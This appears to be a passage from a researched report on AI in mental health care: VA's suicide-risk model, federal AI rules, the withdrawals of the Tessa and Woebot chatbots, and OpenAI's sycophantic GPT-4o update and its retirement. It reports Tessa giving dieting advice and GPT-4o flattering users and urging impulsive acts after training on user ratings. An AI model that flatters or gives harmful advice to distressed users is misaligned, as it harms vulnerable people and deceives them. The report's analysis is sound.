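In March 2024, the non-profit Disabled American Veterans criticised the model for using men as its baseline and leaving out military sexual trauma, meaning sexual assault or harassment during service. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell VA they have experienced it. The organisation asked VA to add military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence to the model.

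Two months later, *Artificial Intelligence*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom The Fuller Project, reported that the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but not to any group of women. The suicide rate among women veterans had risen 24% between 2020 and 2021, about four times the rise among men.

Matthew Miller, VA's executive director for suicide prevention, replied that VA had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables. He told The Fuller Project that VA left military sexual trauma out of the model because other variables predicted suicide more strongly.

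Choosing variables by how much they improve predictions for all patients can leave women badly served, because more than nine-tenths of the patients are men. A factor that greatly raises the risk for women may hardly affect the overall result. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans said in Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* that many people never report the trauma, so its apparent effect in the records may be misleading, and that leaving it out of the model also disregards those who did report it.

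VA denied that the model prioritised men as such but confirmed that being male raised the score. Men do have a higher suicide rate. Women made up 7% of flagged patients in 2017 and 2018, compared with about 9% of all VA patients in 2024, so they were not drastically underrepresented. These percentages don't show whether the model found the women at greatest risk, and accuracy figures for women alone would help answer that. VA said it had tested the model for fairness but refused to give The Fuller Project data on flagged veterans without a formal freedom of information request.

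Miller, VA's head of suicide prevention, also said he wasn't sure what the department was doing to comply with presidential orders on AI. If he didn't know, veterans were unlikely to find out who was accountable for the model's fairness.

In September 2024 Jon Tester, who chaired the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, responded to the criticism by introducing a bill that would have required VA to include "risk factors weighted for women". By October VA was testing replacement models, and it began using version 2.0 in June 2025, 15 months after the Disabled American Veterans report.

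### Version 2.0

The new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as predictors and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide* summarises a *BMJ Mental Health* study of the model. The developers used records of more than seven million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and 650 predictors, more than ten times as many as before. They also replaced the single formula with ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models.

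The laboratory reports that version 2.0 identifies more cases, concentrates more of the risk in the flagged group and performs equitably across demographic groups. Its summary gives no figures for these improvements, including the share of suicides the new model identifies.

Dropping race from the inputs doesn't guarantee equal treatment, as the American care-programme score showed. A fair test for VA would be to repeat the count by Levis and colleagues and see whether Black, Native American and older veterans who die by suicide are still less likely to have been near the top of the model's risk ranking.

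The training data also end before the COVID-19 pandemic. Most come from years when the original programme was running, so successful outreach could have distorted the records. The distortion is probably small, since the evaluations found no effect on deaths.

Better prediction has not yet been shown to reduce deaths. VA does not appear to have published an evaluation of version 2.0's effect on suicides, and the old model's results suggest that such an evaluation would take years. Even if the new model raised the number of people on the list who would otherwise die within a month from about three to about seven, staff would still have to reach them and offer something that works.

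A smaller experiment is reason for similar caution. *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* describes refitting the old model for veterans involved with the courts or prisons, who have one of the highest suicide rates among VA patients. The retrained model correctly flagged more patients who went on to attempt suicide, but no more of those who died by suicide. Using it would add about five veterans a month to the programme.

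VA could learn more while still calling everyone now on the list. It could offer the programme to randomly chosen patients just below the cut-off and compare them with the rest of that group. The trial could measure suicide attempts and hospital admissions within a year or two, although a reliable result on deaths would require a very large number of patients.

### The White House memorandum

Since April 2025, VA has also had to follow the government-wide AI rules in memorandum M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or safety. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if they use it as a principal basis for assessing patients'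 risk, which appears to describe REACH VET. Human oversight does not by itself exempt a system.

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- Test the system before deployment.
- Complete an impact assessment and keep it up to date.
- Monitor performance and look for harm.
- Train the staff who use the system.
- Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
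- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment is the most useful of these for accountability. It must state the expected benefit and consider how using the AI, or not using it, could affect the public's rights and privacy. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Under the memorandum, that official should be at the "lowest appropriate level" and preferably someone who answers for the programme's results. This should put the decision close to people who understand the tool, though a junior signatory may find it hard to stop a programme that the department's leaders have praised to Congress.

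An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

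If a high-impact system does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" its use. The memorandum doesn't define "safely". For a suicide model, it would presumably mean finding high-risk patients another way and having staff keep calling those already on the list. The duty to stop depends on whether VA has met all the requirements or obtained a waiver, not on whether patients do better with the tool. VA could therefore have to withdraw an effective model, or be allowed to keep one that saves nobody.

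The right of appeal is a poor fit for REACH VET. A veteran whom the model does not flag receives no decision to appeal, and probably doesn't know that it ranked him. The memorandum describes this kind of risk, in which a system "silently declines to take an action", but gives the veteran no way to find out that this has happened. A footnote adds that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public. Enforcement therefore depends on the agencies, the budget office and any pressure from outsiders.

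### What agencies had done by April 3, 2026

Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by then and checked their public inventories of AI uses. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that had posted no update.

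Agencies could also avoid the requirements by reclassifying a system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two deployed systems, including a Microsoft chatbot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. Some of these changes may have been correct, but each one removed the agency's duty under the memorandum to test and monitor the system.

VA said it had complied. It published an updated inventory with nine compliance fields filled in for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had retired four others or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, which exempted them. This is more than several other departments had disclosed, and it gives outsiders something to check. But a completed field shows only that VA gave an answer. FedScoop did not report which four systems VA withdrew or what happened to the patients and staff who used them.

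The inventory is also a poor record of removals. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that VA listed 367 AI uses for 2025, of which 138 were deployed and 72 retired. VA counts a use as retired if it has discontinued its "development and/or use", so the 72 include both projects abandoned during development and tools that may have been helping patients.

### Congress and the inspectors

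Congress has mostly encouraged the use of the suicide model. At a House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing (*Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), VA's chief AI officer, Charles Worthington, said that REACH VET had identified over 130,000 veterans and reduced suicide attempts. His opening statement did not mention the finding on deaths, which VA analysts had published two months earlier. In a later funding law, Congress encouraged VA to use predictive modelling to prevent suicide and provided $698 million for suicide prevention overall.

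The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, was more cautious. Its witness told the hearing that 64% of VA's AI uses in 2024 were high-impact. In a written statement, GAO (2025) listed 26 IT management recommendations that VA had yet to carry out, and another on updating its AI inventory.

In January 2026, VA's inspector general, who can investigate the department but does not run its programmes, reported on a newer kind of AI. Staff were using two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, to summarise patients' care and draft clinical notes. The *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned of a potential risk to patient safety. MeriTalk quoted its finding that the health system had no "formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve" the risks.

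The VA Office of Inspector General's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), found that VA had not classified the chatbots as high-impact, although it had given that label to an AI scribe with similar functions. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but inspectors found that 79 of the 135 prompts in a library shared by staff were clinical. The leaders also stressed the responsibility of individual users. That puts the burden on clinicians, who did not choose the tool and have no record of how often it has misled others.

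The inspectors also found that two offices, the National AI Institute and the chief AI officer's team, had coordinated health care AI in 2025 without a formal governance relationship. Neither had worked closely with VA's patient safety centre on the chatbots. Safety reports had no category for AI, and staff could not later identify which notes a chatbot had drafted. If a chatbot left a suicide attempt out of a summary, VA would have had trouble linking that error to similar ones elsewhere, or knowing which patients to check after switching the chatbot off.

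The inspector general recommended that VA address the use and oversight of these chatbots, evaluate them as high-impact AI with the required safeguards, and include AI risks in its existing safety programmes. VA's under secretary for health agreed with the last two recommendations and "in principle" with the first. In response to the January warning, VA had already brought its AI and patient safety staff into closer contact and started work with the Defense Health Agency on letting staff report AI-related events.

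## Mental health chatbots withdrawn by their providers: Tessa and Woebot

Unlike the chatbots that worried the VA's inspectors, which drafted notes for clinicians, Tessa and Woebot talked directly to users. An eating disorder charity withdrew Tessa in May 2023, within a day of seeing that it had given dieting advice. Woebot's maker closed its app in June 2025 after nine weeks' notice. Published accounts of the two decisions do not mention a formal committee.

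### A scripted chatbot and its trial

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, began funding the work on Tessa in 2018. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the researchers who wrote its content, and X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, supplied the software. Tessa took users through a course of eight conversations about body image, based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers designed the course for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one.

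Tessa picked its replies from a script and could not compose new ones. Software helped choose the reply by sorting users' comments into positive, negative and unsure, which is why *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based.

Scripted replies can still be inappropriate. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who typed "Don't eat" when Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal. Tessa told the user to take a moment for a pat on the back. The team replaced the praise with neutral thanks, which still did not address the user's plan not to eat.

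The researchers found such faults by reading transcripts every month for six months. They reviewed more than 150,000 messages in at most 60 hours. Chan and colleagues advised continuing these reviews after a chatbot is finished, because a later change could introduce new problems.

A randomised trial then tested the scripted version on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Half the comparison was weak, since the other women were simply put on a waiting list, and people may improve a little when they are given anything at all. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports these results:

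| Tessa compared with the waiting list | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about weight and shape | Larger fall (0.20 standard deviations) | Larger fall (0.19) |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | Larger fall (0.29) | No significant difference |
| Odds of not having a clinical eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

The effects on symptoms were small, and Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far women had absorbed the ideal of thinness. The result in the last row, which matters most to patients, has a wide confidence interval at six months (1.26 to 3.59), but it suggests that the scripted Tessa may have prevented some eating disorders.

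### The supplier changes how Tessa answers

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa, so they could write new answers to users' questions. Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, called this an "enhanced question and answer feature" and said that NEDA's contract allowed it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that Cass had not consulted NEDA or obtained its permission. NEDA thought it was still offering the closed system from the trial.

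There were warnings before the scandal. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa advised her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws said this wording came from the script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. If both are right, someone outside her team had already altered the script. Rauws described a second incident in early 2023, when NEDA reported an answer that the generative feature had produced. Thompson told Michigan Public that she didn't know which incident he meant (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023).

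No published account describes anyone outside Cass reviewing the new version before its release. Rauws said that the company had restricted the feature to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. These design choices don't replace having an eating disorder specialist read the answers. At the pace of the original reviews, one person could have read 25,000 messages in about ten hours.

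### The same weeks in May 2023

NEDA was also closing its staffed helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 27 | Helpline staff notify NEDA that they have formed a union |
| March 31 | NEDA tells the staff that it will close the helpline and lay them off |
| May 24 | NPR, the US public radio network, reports the closure and the plans for Tessa |
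| May 29 | Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who has had an eating disorder, publicises Tessa's dieting advice |
| May 30 | NEDA announces that it has taken Tessa down |
| June 1 | Closing date for the helpline in NEDA's notice to users |

Maxwell had asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its replies included advice to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told Tessa that she hated her body and also got weight-loss advice. She explained in KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* that a focus on weight loss fuels these illnesses.

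Cheddar's *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line* reports that NEDA first said somebody had "hacked" the chatbot. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, Thompson then said that traffic had risen by 600%, that "bad actors" were trying to trick Tessa, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had been off message. Many people probably were testing Tessa after the news reports, but Maxwell got the advice by asking an ordinary question.

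The 0.1% figure is also a poor measure of safety. It represents about 25 messages out of a total that seems to include every scripted greeting and prompt. A board would want to know how often Tessa gave dieting advice when someone with an eating disorder asked about food or weight. Nobody appears to have published that figure, or any count of users who came to harm. The evidence against Tessa consists of screenshots and accounts from people who knew enough to recognise bad advice. That was ample reason to stop Tessa, because a user who was ill might have followed the advice without telling anyone.

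### Who withdrew Tessa, and what was left

NEDA decided to remove Tessa less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it her screenshots. Reports don't name the person who gave the order. As the deployer, the charity could take Tessa off its website, but it had not controlled the change that made removal necessary, and said it had not known about it.

NEDA could also have asked Cass to switch off the generative feature and restore the scripted version. That would have kept the benefits seen in the trial but required NEDA to trust a supplier that had already changed the product once. Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the university researchers had revalidated all its content. It does not seem to have come back, as NEDA's *Get Help* page listed no chatbot in April 2025.

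The page listed a screening questionnaire, a directory of treatment providers, three helplines run by other organisations, and national crisis lines. NEDA had offered a similar questionnaire and directory when it withdrew Tessa. These resources are useful to somebody looking for a clinic, but they are a weaker substitute for the volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders. One volunteer recalled a suicidal 11-year-old whose parents had told her they didn't believe in eating disorders.

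NEDA did have reasons to close the helpline. Contacts had more than doubled since the start of the pandemic, and many callers were in crisis, which volunteers were not trained to handle. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies could take 6 to 11 days. NEDA denied that its decision was related to the union.

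Thompson also denied that Tessa was ever meant to replace the helpline. This is hard to reconcile with what NEDA told its own people on March 31, when the board's chair spoke of "a transition to Tessa" and an email to volunteers announced a pivot to AI. Even the scripted Tessa would have been a bad replacement because of dataset shift. The researchers had excluded people who already had an eating disorder from the study, but the helpline served them, along with children and people thinking of suicide.

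NEDA and Cass both apologised, and NEDA had to explain itself to journalists. But none of the accounts mentions a regulator or other outside body that held either organisation accountable for the untested change.

### Woebot closes with nine weeks' notice

Woebot, launched in 2017, was a chatbot that used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy to help with anxiety, low mood and similar problems. In a small randomised trial that year, symptoms of depression fell more among students who used it for two weeks than among students who received only written information. Its maker later developed a separate treatment for postpartum depression, which the FDA named a Breakthrough Device in 2021. That status speeds up the FDA's review of a promising product but does not permit the company to sell it.

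HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported on April 28 that Woebot Health had told users by email that the app would close on June 30. Users could download their conversations until that day, and the company promised to anonymise all account data after July 31. Anonymising removes identifying details but may leave the company with the rest, which could include what users wrote about their worst moments.

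The usual figure for Woebot's reach, 1.5 million people, appears in *The Woebot Obituary*, a blog post, and covers everyone who used Woebot over its lifetime. The number who still relied on it in April 2025 would be a better measure of the harm from closing it, but that number does not seem to be public.

Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT that the chatbot shut down mainly because meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation was expensive and difficult (*Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025). She also argued that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it. The company wanted to add generative AI, but the FDA had given no guidance on how to test products built on large language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would avoid the FDA.

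The FDA did not order the closure. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* states that the agency had not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot's products for adults, adolescents or new mothers. Woebot had still been available for eight years, as many wellness apps are without FDA authorisation. The requirements were therefore more of an obstacle to the business the company wanted to build than to the app it already had. They probably mattered so much because of money. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told FDA advisers later that year that insurers tended to cover prescription digital treatments that the FDA had cleared, and did not yet cover standalone chatbots.

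### Harm in one case, cost in the other

Tessa and Woebot each had a favourable randomised trial, and Tessa's was longer. But Cass had changed Tessa since its trial, so by 2023 the results no longer applied to the version people were using.

The reason for a removal should affect how it is carried out. A company has less excuse for leaving patients without help if it closes a tool to save money than if it closes it to protect them. Tessa's dangerous answers justified switching it off at once and looking for alternatives afterwards. Woebot's maker faced no such emergency, and nine weeks' notice gave users time to save their records and find other help.

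Someone who loses a cautious, scripted chatbot may turn to a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT, whose maker faces different decisions about retraining and retiring it. Removing the safer product could then leave that person worse off, though nobody seems to have followed Woebot's users to find out whether this happened.

A third founder, Joe Braidwood, shut down Yara AI, a therapy chatbot launched in 2024, after concluding that it was too dangerous (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). His caution is to his credit, but a founder who can close an app on his own judgement can also decide to keep it running.

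### What the FDA's advisers said

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by then, but none of this kind. The committee can only advise the agency. Its chair said the meeting would not focus on general-purpose chatbots.

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. Members thought it could help people who would otherwise go untreated, especially in rural areas. They worried that it might miss signs of self-harm, make up advice, or change over time. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that they wanted a doctor to assess each patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms worsened. They also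 considered waiting lists a poor comparison for trials, a criticism that applies to the kind of evidence Tessa had.

Members thought that selling such a chatbot over the counter would be much riskier, and that letting it diagnose and treat several conditions without a clinician would be the riskiest. They wanted even stronger evidence for anyone aged 21 or under. Prescription would also help if the product were withdrawn, because a doctor knows which patients were using it and can call them. The FDA's questions did not cover withdrawal.

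Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who had worked on the original Tessa, described a more hopeful example. His team's early generative chatbots, trained on online forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or useless replies. The team then trained another chatbot, Therabot, on conversations written by experts, and it reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. Staff read all its messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary. Because the trial tested Therabot with this supervision, a company that offered it unsupervised could not assume it would be as safe. Another speaker, Brooke Trainum, maintained that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment.

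One committee member, Dr Clarkson, asked who would be accountable once such devices were on the market. Jacobson answered that developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, said that in practice deployers are usually liable. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) also records a warning from Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen that companies might use FDA authorisation as a shield against harmed patients.

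Tessa shows why Jacobson's rule needs more detail. Researchers wrote the script, Cass ran and changed the software, and NEDA offered it to the public. "The developer" could mean the researchers or Cass, but only Cass made the change. A rule that made whoever alters a tool responsible for retesting it would have made it clearer who was accountable.

### State laws

Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) names Illinois among the states that had acted before the FDA's meeting. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. It bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, and for tasks such as keeping notes if they review the output. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with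 clients or make treatment decisions. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The ban gives Illinois a clear person to hold accountable, because a licensed therapist can lose her licence. But it may also deprive people of a helpful tool, including those who can't get a therapist. The ban might not cover a chatbot like Tessa, because the Act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and NEDA always said that Tessa was not a replacement for treatment.

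Utah passed a less restrictive law in 2025. It requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and limits what companies may do with users' data. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators to have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users. People injured by a violation can sue for compensation themselves, without relying on a regulator. None of the three laws sets a notice period for closing a chatbot that people rely on.

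## OpenAI's decisions to retrain ChatGPT and retire GPT-4o

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that runs on large language models, which OpenAI updates or replaces several times a year. No doctor prescribes it, and people use it for schoolwork and programming, but many also talk to it when they are in distress. OpenAI acknowledges in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that people turn to it "in the most difficult of moments". Some of them may have lost access to a mental health app such as Woebot.

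OpenAI is both ChatGPT's developer and its deployer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025.

These users are customers rather than patients. A therapist generally can't drop a patient in crisis without giving notice and helping them find someone else, but it is far from clear that a company offering a general chatbot has any such duty. One lawsuit tries to apply medical rules to ChatGPT. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a license when it drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures.

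### The flattering update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then talked to, and finished by the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, and OpenAI could end it quickly because it still had the older version.

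OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose. Late in training, the model answers sample prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

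In a hypothetical example, a user says he will stop seeing his friends because they don't understand him. One reply praises his decision and another gently questions it. Each signal scores both replies out of ten.

| | Main signal | User ratings | Combined score if ratings count for 20% | Combined score if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that praises him | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
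| Reply that questions him | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

Training favours the questioning reply until user ratings count for more than a third of the total, and then it favours praise. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot. The ratings have some value, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But they record whether a user liked the answer at the time, which for someone in distress can be very different from whether it helped.

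### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their responses with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had trained the model to earn good ratings before using them as evidence that the training had worked.

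Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were working on emotional reliance, but OpenAI's release process tested for neither. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

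OpenAI acted on favourable numbers despite a vague objection from experienced people, and later called this "the wrong call". Michigan Medicine's committee had done the opposite in 2020, when it turned off its sepsis alerts in response to nurses' complaints. Neither choice is always right, because testers can object to a change merely because it is unfamiliar. In OpenAI's case, though, delay would have done very little harm, since the existing version worked and no user was waiting for a treatment.

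Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected a subtle change.

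This is a fuller explanation than most hospitals have given of similar decisions. But it doesn't include the name of anyone who approved the release or an estimate of how many people followed bad advice during those days. The promises were also voluntary, so at that point users had to rely on OpenAI to report whether it kept them.

### Retraining with clinicians, October 2025

OpenAI's next large change was aimed at people in distress. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, by then GPT-5, on October 3, 2025. The company had worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians. They wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of responses and commented on OpenAI's approach.

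OpenAI staff wrote detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, describing good and bad answers in three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They used the guides to teach the model and to grade it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the results in three ways.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
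|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable answers in automated tests, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable answers in automated tests, retrained GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The tests used conversations chosen because models tend to handle them badly, so a score of 91% doesn't mean 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide go wrong. OpenAI also says its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, a setting where its safeguards had been weaker.

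Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated graders did. On emotional reliance, undesired answers fell from 50% to 3% in the automated tests, a drop of 94%, while clinicians who reviewed 507 responses found a drop of 42%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5. The automated graders may also have found a larger improvement because they applied the same guides that OpenAI had used to teach the model.

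The clinicians also disagreed with one another about whether a response was acceptable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair. How far this exceeds chance depends on the share of responses they accepted, which OpenAI doesn't give. Two clinicians who each accepted half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, well below 71%. If each accepted 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be hardly any better.

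Because clinicians disagree, the "desired behaviour" in these results is partly OpenAI's own choice among competing professional opinions. OpenAI also trained the model to meet that standard and reported how well it did. The disagreement is no reason to leave clinicians out, since psychiatrists disagree about real patients too.

None of the figures measures what happened to users afterwards. An answer that gives a crisis line and urges someone to call a friend is probably better than one that agrees with a delusion, but OpenAI hasn't shown that fewer people came to harm. That would be hard to study, because OpenAI seldom learns what users do after they close the app.

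### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI also estimated how many people these changes might affect in a given week:

- About 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.
- About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
- About 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

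The groups overlap. OpenAI had said that spring that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people. By comparison, the VA's suicide prevention programme flags about 6,300 veterans a month. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these crises, because any service with so many users will have some who are suicidal.

The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If 1,500 of every million users are suicidal, and software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The estimated share would then be about 0.23% instead of 0.15%. A slightly stricter or looser detector could change the estimate by hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI warns that its figures may change significantly as its methods improve.

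Risk can also build up over many messages, none of which would look alarming alone. In separate work on this problem, OpenAI tested what it calls safety summaries and found that in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. User ratings are useful for checking that a safeguard doesn't spoil ordinary conversations, but they can't show that it protects anyone.

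### GPT-4o is removed, restored and retired

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but brought the model back for paying subscribers after users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to it. OpenAI said it restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

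On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. This gave users 15 days' notice, compared with nine weeks for Woebot. The company said it had used the feedback from August to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not present the retirement as a safety measure.

The 0.1% figure understates the loss. It amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million using ChatGPT on a given day. It also appears to count all users, although free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. If one user in 20 was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The figure also does not measure how much each person relied on the model. Those still selecting GPT-4o six months after OpenAI first tried to remove it probably included the people who would miss it most.

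In February, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people making their own replacements for the model, and a psychologist attributed the difficulty of letting go to "feel-good hormones". OpenAI had left GPT-4o available through its API, the service that lets programmers connect its models to their own software. Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT may therefore have left these users with the same model but without the protections that OpenAI builds into ChatGPT, such as reminders to take a break or the transfer of sensitive conversations to a safer model.

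People who switched to an approved replacement could lose that model too. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company withdrew the GPT-5.1 models on March 11, less than four weeks after retiring GPT-4o.

### Harm and reliance

The case for retiring GPT-4o is that it was dangerous to some people. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents people suing OpenAI, argues that the company designed its chatbot to exploit users' vulnerabilities and make them dependent. Two of its clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are now recovering. These are allegations by one side in a lawsuit, but OpenAI had also found that one version of GPT-4o reinforced negative emotions, and clinicians rated GPT-4o's answers to people in crisis well below those of the retrained GPT-5.

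Defenders of GPT-4o can argue that it gave them warmth and company that its successors did not, and that OpenAI took this away for commercial reasons. An adult who isn't delusional or suicidal may reasonably prefer a friendlier chatbot, and losing a daily source of comfort can hurt even if that source is software. The evidence for this view is weak because it comes mostly from users who protested in public.

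Both views may be right, since the agreeable manner that comforted one person could have confirmed another's delusion. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many people were in each position and how badly the loss affected them. No study appears to have followed users who lost GPT-4o to see whether their mental health got better or worse.

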